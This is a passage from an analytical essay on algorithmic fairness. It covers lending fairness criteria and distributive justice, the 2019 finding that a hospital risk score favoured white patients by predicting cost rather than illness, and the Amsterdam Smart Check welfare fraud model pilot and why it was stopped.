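| Demographic parity | All applicants | 1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal |
| Equal opportunity | Applicants who would repay | 1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal |
| Predictive parity | Applicants whom the bank approves | 1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting |

Read this way, equal opportunity is quite a reasonable rule for a bank. In the lending model, everyone who would repay gains 75 points from a loan, so equal true positive rates give these people the same expected gain in both groups. Demographic parity is harder to defend, because some applicants would gain 75 points from a loan and others would lose 150. Predictive parity fits worst, because it would mean that people acquire equal claims by being approved, and it is hard to see why approval would have that effect.

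Equality is only one possible pattern for distributing utility. In the lending example with no constraint, the average gain is 10.5 points in group A and 42 in group B. Group A's average can't exceed 12, so to equalise expected utility for all applicants the bank would have to cut approvals in group B from 80% to about 23%. Under maximin, the bank could approve 40% of group A and still approve 80% of group B. A sufficiency rule with a minimum of 10 points would require no change. A prioritarian rule, which adds up everyone's utility but gives more weight to the worse-off group, would favour the extra loans to group A. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats the framework and stresses that equal claims do not require equal utility.

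*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) observes that the standard fairness criteria seem to assume an egalitarian theory of justice, but apply it to decisions or outcomes instead of utilities. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) suggests that institutions should work out what the people involved value and who has a claim to what, then derive a criterion from the answers instead of picking one from a list.

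This defence works, but accepting it means accepting much of the critics' case. It shows that a parity criterion can follow from a coherent moral view, and what somebody has to believe to use one. It also implies that the usual criteria are wrong whenever the same decision is worth different amounts to people with equal claims, as it often is with loans. The defence still compares group averages, so the complaint about inequality within groups remains.

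### What counts as a benefit, and to whom

All of these proposals depend on numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for a person. For a loan, these numbers differ so much that they could justify opposite policies.

| | Loan that the borrower repays | Loan that the borrower does not repay | Refusal of somebody who would have repaid | Refusal of somebody who would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
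| Liu and colleagues | +75 | −150 | 0 | 0 |
| Hu and Chen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heidari and colleagues | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sadi and colleagues | The person's own valuation | 0 | 0 | The person's own valuation |

A loan that ends in default is the worst result in the first row and the best in the third. Each choice has some justification. A credit score affects whether a person can borrow later, a positive label is easy to count, and people do care whether they got more or less than they deserved. But only the first row is meant to measure what happens to the borrower afterwards, and a credit score leaves out most of that, including what the borrower did with the money.

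Even with a good measure of each person's utility, a planner needs a way to compare utility between people. Suppose a bank has one loan left, which would raise one applicant's utility by 3 and another's by 2. Doubling all of the second applicant's numbers would represent her preferences equally well, but she would then come first, by 4 to 3. Nothing in her choices determines which scale is right. Heidari and colleagues deal with this by giving everybody the same utility function. This is simple and impartial, but it means that a refusal counts as no worse for a single parent with no savings than for anyone else with the same prediction and outcome.

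Kasy and Abebe describe another solution, which is to value a decision at the sum of money that the person affected would regard as equally good. If a rich applicant would accept $1,000 in place of a loan and a poor one $200, lending to the rich applicant adds more to the unweighted total, even if the poor one needs the loan more. A planner can correct this by giving each dollar of benefit to the poor applicant more than five times the weight of a dollar to the rich one. The moral judgement then lies entirely in the choice of weights, and people disagree about those as much as they disagree about fairness criteria.

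Pareto comparisons avoid the problem, because they require only knowing whether each person is better or worse off than before. But they can seldom rank the options. None of the models P, Q and R dominates another, since each is best for somebody. Hu and Chen think a government can legitimately compare people's utilities when it acts as the planner. It is less clear that a private bank can, because its customers never chose it to weigh their interests against each other. Sen raises a deeper objection, that people used to hardship may be satisfied with little, so their utility understates what they lack.

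Kasy adds that somebody has to decide whose welfare to include. A loan affects the borrower's family, and a bank's losses may raise interest rates for its other customers. He suggests estimating the effect of a decision by comparing people who have the same recorded characteristics but received different decisions. A bank with a strict threshold lends to nobody below it, so it can't learn from its own records what a loan would have done for those applicants. It could find out by approving some of them at random, but in the lending model, approved applicants with a 50% chance of repaying would lose 37.5 points on average.

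## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give extra attention to people with complex health needs. The programmes have too few places, and a health system's records don't show what a place would do for each patient. Like a bank choosing borrowers, the health system therefore relies on a model that predicts something its records do contain. In October 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in *Science* that one of these scores favoured white patients over equally ill Black patients. The score predicted how much patients would cost, but health systems used it as a measure of how ill they would be.

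### Equal scores, unequal illness

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with scores in the 97th percentile or above were automatically considered for enrolment. For those from the 55th to the 96th, the decision depended partly on their doctor's opinion.

The researchers had insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare the scores with the patients' health. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, according to NIHCM's summary of the study, *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

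To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* gives some of the reasons the researchers suggested. Black patients are more likely to be poor, and poorer patients use medical services less, even when insured, because of distance and lack of time. Doctors may also recommend less treatment for Black patients.

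Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $1,600 on each chronic illness of a Black patient. With four illnesses, the white patient costs $8,000 and the Black patient $6,400. A model that perfectly predicts these costs ranks the white patient higher. If the cut-off is $8,000, a white patient needs four illnesses to qualify and a Black patient needs five. This can happen without race as an input to the model, and the commercial score did not use race.

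### What an audit could have found

The score was close to calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same health care costs. An auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) contrast this fault with one in pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. Oximeters have the right target but are less accurate for Black patients. An ordinary comparison of accuracy can reveal that problem, but it can't reveal that a model has the wrong target.

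In the example with the $8,000 cut-off, suppose each group has 100 patients with at least four illnesses, 60 of whom have exactly four. The model makes no mistakes about who will cost $8,000 or more, so it satisfies calibration, predictive parity and equalized odds. If the auditor changes the outcome to "has at least four illnesses", the true positive rate is 100% for white patients and 40% for Black patients, so the model fails equalized odds. The central comparison in the 2019 study was a kind of calibration check that used illness instead of cost. A fairness criterion can therefore expose the fault once somebody supplies the right outcome, but it gives the auditor no reason to look for another outcome.

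Demographic parity does not use a target variable, but enforcing it here would have made the problem worse. Black patients were 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so they were already about one and a half times as likely as white patients to be selected. Equalizing the rates would have taken places away from them.

Even a check against illness can miss the problem if it uses only an overall average. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data that the 2019 researchers had released in place of the confidential records. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, and the observed average was 1.36. They then grouped patients with similar medical histories. In the sickest large group, about a third of the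 records, the score predicted an average of 0.78 conditions too few, and in the healthier groups it predicted too many.

The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. That sickest group included 49% of their records, compared with 33% of white patients' records, so an error that affected everyone in the group affected Black patients more often. Within the group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. A cost model that Modenesi and colleagues trained themselves also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit by race alone would not show.

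### Changing the target

Once the researchers knew what was wrong, they could fix it simply by training new models on different targets and keeping the rest of the procedure.

| Target variable | Black patients' share of the high-priority group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14% |
| Avoidable cost | 21% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 27% |

Even an insurer that cared only about money might prefer the second target to the first, because a care programme can't save money on treatment that a patient will need anyway. The third target nearly doubles Black patients' share but leaves it well below the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation exchanged patients using illnesses already in the data, which a model has to predict.

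The study did not name the developer, but Wyden (2024), a US senator, identifies it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. The developer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version of the score that combined predictions of cost and health. The new version reduced Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score by 84% according to NIHCM, or 86% according to Chicago Booth.

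Optum was less accommodating in public. In a statement to Healthcare Finance News, it called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" and described the cost model as one of many pieces of information for choosing patients. That description fits the patients whose doctors had a say, but it fits those above the automatic cut-off less well. New York regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

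It is unclear how many patients have benefited from the repair, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a corrected Impact Pro in use. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms remained in use and that developers still presented predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs". *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review, found only seven studies that tried to reduce bias in existing models or datasets.

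Noam and colleagues took a different approach to correcting an algorithm that identifies homeless Medicaid patients for housing and health support. They adjusted it, with stakeholders reviewing the results, until it selected racial and ethnic groups at equal rates. Whether equal rates are the right goal depends on whether the groups have equal needs, as the 12% and 17.7% in the 2019 study show.

A better score also changes only the first stage of a programme. In *When the Process Is the Problem*, Wang, Rowe and Manaskie (2023) found disparities by race, ethnicity and language at every stage of one large health system's care management, from selection to outreach.

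A developer without usable health records can't train a model to predict illness instead of cost, but it may be able to improve a cost model by removing some of its inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost on the synthetic data. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used the 128 that remained after past costs and demographics were left out. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more people who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

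This happens because an input can improve predictions of the target while making predictions of the real outcome worse. If two patients have the same recorded illnesses but one cost more last year, the extra spending suggests that he will cost more again, but it may only mean that he finds it easier to see a doctor. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, developers should drop an input if it is related to the target and the real outcome in opposite directions among people with the same values on the other inputs. To apply the rule, developers need some data on the real outcome or a defensible assumption about it.

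### Who should choose the target

The case is a good argument for working on models. The researchers could nearly double Black patients' share of the high-priority group by changing the target to a variable already in the data, without first reforming American health care. Technical methods may also help to find such faults. The 2025 paper *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a metric, AEquity, that detected the bias in the cost target using a sample of 1,024 records.

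However, AEquity chose among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, all of which the 2019 researchers had already proposed. They had found the fault by asking what the programme was for. The *Playbook* makes that question the first step of an audit, where somebody has to write down the ideal target, meaning what the model should predict, before comparing it with the actual one. In its worked example, the hospital's team describes the score as a "risk engine" and doesn't know which variable it predicts, although the developer's promotional material contains the answer.

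Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that auditors should be required to ask about a system's purpose. They write that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective can give an unequal policy the authority of a technical certificate. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision. They also want the people affected to influence the objective before anyone uses the system. The impact assessment in the European Union's AI Act encourages such participation only "where appropriate".

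They overstate what a new target would have achieved by crediting it with the rise to 46.5%. Their first question would still have been useful, because somebody at Optum or the health system would have had to explain in writing why cost was a good measure of need. But the explanation might have satisfied everyone, since sick people do generally cost more, and the 2019 researchers themselves considered the choice reasonable on some level. The researchers needed data on illness to show how badly the measure failed.

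Obermeyer's proposal to the Senate is narrower and easier to enforce. Developers would have to state what their algorithm predicts, and buyers would test those predictions on independent data, overall and for protected groups, without needing to see inside the model. This would stop a company from selling a cost model as a measure of need, but it leaves the buyer to decide what to ask for. Patients who had struggled to get appointments could have told a buyer that low spending doesn't mean good health, which is a strong argument for consulting them early.

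Recorded illness is also an imperfect target. A patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed, so a count of chronic conditions still understates the needs of people with poor access to care, though by less than cost does. Obermeyer and colleagues describe an organisation that wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar. A model trained on all patients would have treated those without a test result as healthy. The organisation instead trained its model only on people who had taken the test, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. In early results, these patients were disproportionately people of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

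### The sickest patients and those who would benefit most

Even a perfect measure of future illness would not show which patients a programme helps. These scores assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, as MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the 2019 study point out. Choosing patients is purely a matter of prediction only if that assumption is true. Otherwise, hospitals need to know how each patient would do with the programme's help and without it, and no record contains both. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues for this reason that better labels cannot completely solve the problem. For example, if treatment is keeping a patient's asthma mild, the record of mild asthma is accurate but doesn't show how ill the patient would be without treatment.

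Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give examples of how the patients with the greatest need may not benefit most from care management. A comatose patient on a ventilator is extremely ill, but a care manager can do little for that patient yet. Someone who has just started insulin, or whose insurer is refusing to pay for a prescription, may be much healthier but benefit much more.

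Researchers compared two ways of ranking patients for a programme meant to reduce emergency visits and hospital stays. The 9,266 patients were in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and all were in the top 30% for predicted risk of such a visit or stay. Some clinics continued to rank patients by that risk. Others switched to ranking them by how much the programme would reduce it, which a model estimated from earlier patients who had and had not taken part. The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20.4%, roughly what two unrelated rankings would produce, or less. Patients at the clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 people per month, against an expected 188.

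A fall of nearly half is surprisingly large. Only 31% of the patients took part in the programme, and among them the estimated fall was 208 visits per 1,000. If nobody else's visits changed, the average across all patients should have fallen by about 64, not 92, so the clinics may have differed in something besides the care. Sheth and colleagues did not assign clinics at random, although visits at the two sets of clinics had followed similar trends before the switch. Programmes that select by risk can also work. *Effective Care Management by Next Generation Accountable Care Organizations* (2020) found that a programme for high-risk patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, reduced hospital admissions and spending. But the study did not test whether other patients would have benefited more.

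If need and benefit diverge, somebody has to choose between them. Suppose a place in the care program would prevent three hospital visits for a moderately ill patient and two for a severely ill one. A utilitarian planner would choose the moderately ill patient if all visits are equally bad, while a planner who gives enough extra weight to the worse-off would choose the severely ill one.

Defining "benefit" is also a choice of target variable. All but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provided the care, and health plans pay Waymark out of the savings when patients make fewer hospital visits. Its model counts a patient as benefiting only if those visits fall, so it records no benefit for someone who gets stable housing through the programme but goes to the emergency department as often as before. The model is also trained on how earlier patients responded. If the programme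 has served one group badly, perhaps because few staff speak the group's language, the model will predict little benefit for its members and rank them lower.

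## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

Amsterdam took many of the precautions that critics of the hospital risk score recommend. When the city built Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, it wrote down what the model was for, tested it for bias, measured the bias of the staff whose judgement it would replace, and consulted welfare recipients. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the staff had, and its errors still fell more heavily on some groups than others. The city stopped the project that November.

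Dutch officials had reason to be careful with fraud detection algorithms. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used one to look for childcare benefit fraud. Over six years the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the law behind SyRI did not fairly balance fraud detection against the right to privacy.

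### Aims, features and training data

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the enforcement department if something looks wrong. Investigators can then request bank records, summon the applicant and, in some cases, visit their home unannounced. Meanwhile, the applicant may have to wait for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. His figure appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

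The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first decision. The city aimed to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

The model used 15 features of each application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one enforcement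 employee then checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it, and somebody in a different department decided whether to pay.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. The city admitted that this label left room for subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been quicker to see a problem in a foreign applicant's file, the model could learn the same pattern.

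Rotterdam had been far less careful. Its model for ranking people already on welfare used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and the city referred the top 10% for investigation. The code included a test for whether some groups were over-represented among those referred, but Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it. The city put the model on hold in mid-2021, before journalists published their findings about it in 2023.

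### What the first model got wrong, and for whom

Amsterdam chose a fairness criterion that the earlier cases did not use. It wanted every group to have the same false positive share, which is the share of all people in the group who are wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so groups should bear that burden equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on this criterion and three others.

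| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's criterion) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants by the fourth, which is one minus the positive predictive value. A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The same pattern appeared in the dispute over COMPAS, for the same reason.

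The base rate, or share of applications worth investigating, can be calculated for each group from the second and third rows. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. So 13.70/25.86, or 53%, of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, and the base rate was 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68/43.88 is 40%, so the base rate was 60%. Both rates are far higher than the roughly 7% of the welfare population whom caseworkers flagged. They probably describe people who had already attracted suspicion, and so are weak evidence of how often Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in general make mistakes.

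The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. When base rates differ, equalizing one measure therefore leaves the other unequal. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to match the Dutch share of 13.70%, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate.

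Someone who thinks that innocent people have an equal claim not to be investigated should prefer the false positive rate. But the city's criterion is easier to calculate, because officials only need to find out whether the people they flagged deserved it. For the false positive rate, they would also need to find out the same about everyone they did not flag.

### Reweighting, and a claim about trade-offs

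The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct this.

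They reweighted the training data, much as researchers do with the Adult dataset. They gave applications worth investigating less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for applications not worth investigating. After retraining, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationalities were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said they could continue because the model "was fair".

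The team had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that the gap grew after the reweighting. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned in a letter that reweighting might help people with a migration background on average and still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

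The gap in false discovery rates also grew. Lighthouse Reports compare this to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, and call the result mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the impossibility theorem, which only rules out meeting all the criteria at once when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. It doesn't prevent a model that fails all the criteria from getting closer to all of them.

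If better information let the city correctly flag another 5% of all Dutch applicants and stop wrongly flagging 2% of all non-Dutch applicants, every gap between the two groups would narrow.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points | First model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.1 |
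| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Reweighting gives a model no new information, so a trade-off between measures is more likely. The false discovery rate was the only one of the four measures on which Dutch applicants did worse, and removing wrong flags from non-Dutch applicants alone makes that gap larger. But this result comes from one repair to one model. A city that believed such trade-offs were unavoidable might give up on collecting better data, which is the one thing that can help on every measure.

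### The pilot

The live pilot probably began in April 2023, the month given in both the Algorithm Register and the city's account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. But according to the joint investigation, officials had set March as the start date, and Lighthouse Reports' methodology puts the pilot between June and August.

The model now flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although its main purpose was to investigate fewer people. The chance that a flagged application was worth investigating barely changed. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men.

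Nobody has established why. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases. The training data could explain that, since more than half of the past investigations in it were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged 7% of people on welfare.

Such a difference can greatly change what a score means. In data where half of all applications are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means that 56 out of 100 similar applications are worth investigating and 44 are not. If the true proportions are 7% and 93%, and applications of each kind otherwise look the same as before, multiplying the 56 by 0.07 and the 44 by 0.93 gives about 4 worthwhile investigations for every 41 needless ones. The same score then means a chance of about 9%. The city could have dealt with this by raising the threshold.

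A low threshold does not obviously explain why the bias changed direction. The subjective labels may have contributed, since the staff who judged applications during the pilot might have used different standards from the staff who produced the training data. Reweighting may also have overcorrected. The team chose the weights to remove a bias measured in older applications, and if that bias was smaller among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would have created a bias in the opposite direction. Neither explanation has been tested.

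Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. Even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 196 women, the corresponding probability would be about 3%.

The city's own evaluation was more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The findings on performance and false positives are hard to reconcile with the results Lighthouse Reports obtained by sending tests to the city, which ran them on the confidential data. Lighthouse Reports has published its code and the totals, so its account is easier to check. The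 evidence on bias may still have been inconclusive, given how few applications there were. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, had made that a condition for continuing. He told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

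### What the Participation Council objected to

Twenty months earlier, in March 2022, the Participation Council had advised the city to end the Smart Check experiment, writing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, had first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021 and gave this advice after two more meetings.

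It gave three reasons. Some variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory. Processing so much personal data was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And the city was using algorithms on its residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The team responded to the first objection by removing age and some other variables. It could do little about the second, because proportionality depends on whether the city should score every applicant, and the fairness criterion only compares applicants with each other. If Smart Check had scored 1,000 people to find 30 cases of fraud, and had wrongly flagged the same share of every group, the Council's objection would have been just as strong. A similar objection succeeded in court against SyRI. The city could have answered that it was also looking for honest errors, which can leave people in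 debt, so 3% understates what it hoped to find. That point was reasonable to debate, but the Council had stopped taking part.

De Koning doubts that the full Council would ever have supported the project. He says there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system, and that its members feared another scandal. He may well be right that no version of the model would have persuaded them, but that does not show that they were unreasonable, because improving the model does not address an objection to being scored at all.

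Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote.

### The caseworkers were biased too

While testing the first model, the team ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which few institutions do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women than men. This bias was the opposite of the first model's and the same as the one that appeared in the pilot.

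Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, thinks ending the project avoided this problem. The city went back to a process it knew was biased, and many of de Zwart's criticisms of the model, such as hidden effects on women with a migration background, also apply to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than humans when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. De Koning and others wanted more time, perhaps a year, to improve the model.

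These are good arguments against treating the end of Smart Check as a victory for fairness. An institution that rejects a model for bias but keeps a process with similar bias has not protected anyone from it. The arguments would justify using a model that was less biased than caseworkers, or equally biased and better at finding errors. Nobody could show that Smart Check was either in the pilot, and it sent more people to investigators. The arguments therefore support another year of testing better than another year of use, and the team could have run those tests without consequences for applicants, as it had in 2022.

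Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was not surprised to hear that the caseworkers were biased. "But we have always said that," she told the reporters. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the requirement that recipients document every change in their circumstances, and the distrust they faced.

The city has since moved slowly to address bias in its caseworkers' decisions. In a letter drafted for the city council in 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has it. A second employee reviews every decision on an application. The city planned to check randomly chosen people as well as those under suspicion, and to see whether bias played a part. Random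 checks are sensible because they show how often each group makes mistakes, regardless of whom caseworkers tend to suspect. They would also have been much better training data than the 3,400 past investigations. But by the time the joint investigation appeared in 2025, a promised report on bias among caseworkers had been postponed several times.

### Five traps

The best-known general account of why such projects fail, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), predates Smart Check's pilot. It argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts and labour markets, and not of the tools inside them. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it, and the paper describes five traps that follow from this habit. Smart Check is a hard test for this account because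 its team was trying to avoid most of these traps.

A team falls into the framing trap when it leaves out part of the system that determines whether people are treated fairly. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a fair risk score that judges follow only some of the time. In Smart Check, several people stood between the flag and the decision. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10 of every 100 applicants in two groups, and the employee who checked the flags dismissed 5 of the 10 in one group but only 2 in the other. The model would satisfy the city's criterion exactly, but 5 people in one group and 8 in the other would go through a needless investigation. Amsterdam did more than most to look beyond the model, by testing its caseworkers and running a live pilot, but its published results are about flags. This gap is common, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audited a public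 employment agency using five years of real decisions and found little evidence on how public-sector systems behave inside the organisations that use them.

The portability trap is using a method designed for one setting in another where it may not fit. Amsterdam may have fallen into it even though the city built its own model from its own records, because those records were about people whom caseworkers already suspected, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts can be too different for one tool, and these two sets of applicants may have been too different as well. But a statistician would call this unrepresentative training data, and the team could find the problem with a random sample of applications, without a theory of social context.

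The formalism trap fits best. Teams fall into it when they treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and is open to legitimate dispute. The city avoided the crudest version by choosing its criterion based on what a needless investigation does to someone, and Selbst and colleagues agree that context should decide between definitions. But once the reweighted model met the criterion for nationality, the team called it fair and moved on to the pilot, although the Participation Council's main objections were still unanswered. Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "rhetorical closure" for declaring a problem solved after redefining it as something one can solve. IJmker made much the same complaint, arguing that what counts as bias and when profiling is justified are political questions that "you cannot put into a checkbox".

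Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, reached a similar conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She explains in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether there is a good reason for it, which people to compare, or how it affects the people it disadvantages.

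The ripple effect trap is overlooking that a new tool can also change how people behave and what an institution values. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in disputes, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". The city trained its staff not to rely too much on the model. The pilot lasted only a few months, which is too short to show whether the training worked, so Smart Check is no evidence for or against this part of the account. The one clear side effect was useful. The city measured its caseworkers' bias, which it probably would not have done without a model to compare them with.

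The last trap is the solutionism trap, in which a team never considers that the best solution may not involve technology. Selbst and colleagues think that people who start with a model and work outwards never get a chance to ask whether they should build it. Amsterdam did get that chance, but took it only after four years, when stopping meant writing off the work. The Council had asked the question earlier, when stopping would have wasted less work. Selbst and colleagues say less about the opposite mistake of assuming that doing without technology is the safe choice. In Amsterdam, that meant leaving the first decision to caseworkers who were also biased.

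The five traps are more useful as a checklist than as an explanation of why the pilot failed. They identify what the city's tests missed, but the pilot may have failed for ordinary statistical reasons, and a team could avoid all five traps and still set its threshold too low.

### People who never claim

In the article published by the Pulitzer Center, De Zwart asked why the city did not instead use its skills to build an algorithm to find residents who qualify for welfare but have never claimed it.

 

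This idea is attractive mainly because mistakes would do much less harm. If Smart Check wrongly flagged somebody, an investigator might go through their bank records. If a model wrongly picked out somebody as entitled to welfare, they would get a letter and perhaps waste an afternoon on a form. The serious mistake would be missing people who were entitled, so the city would have to compare the share of entitled people the model missed in each group.

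Looking for residents who qualify for welfare but have not applied would also carry risks. If the city encouraged someone to apply, paid them and later found that they did not qualify, they could have to repay the money. Smart Check learned from people who had applied, and the city has no such data on people who never did. To find them, it would need to combine records on the income, assets and households of residents who had asked for nothing, which raises the same questions about privacy and proportionality as a search for fraud. People might accept this more readily for their own benefit, but the city would have to ask them.

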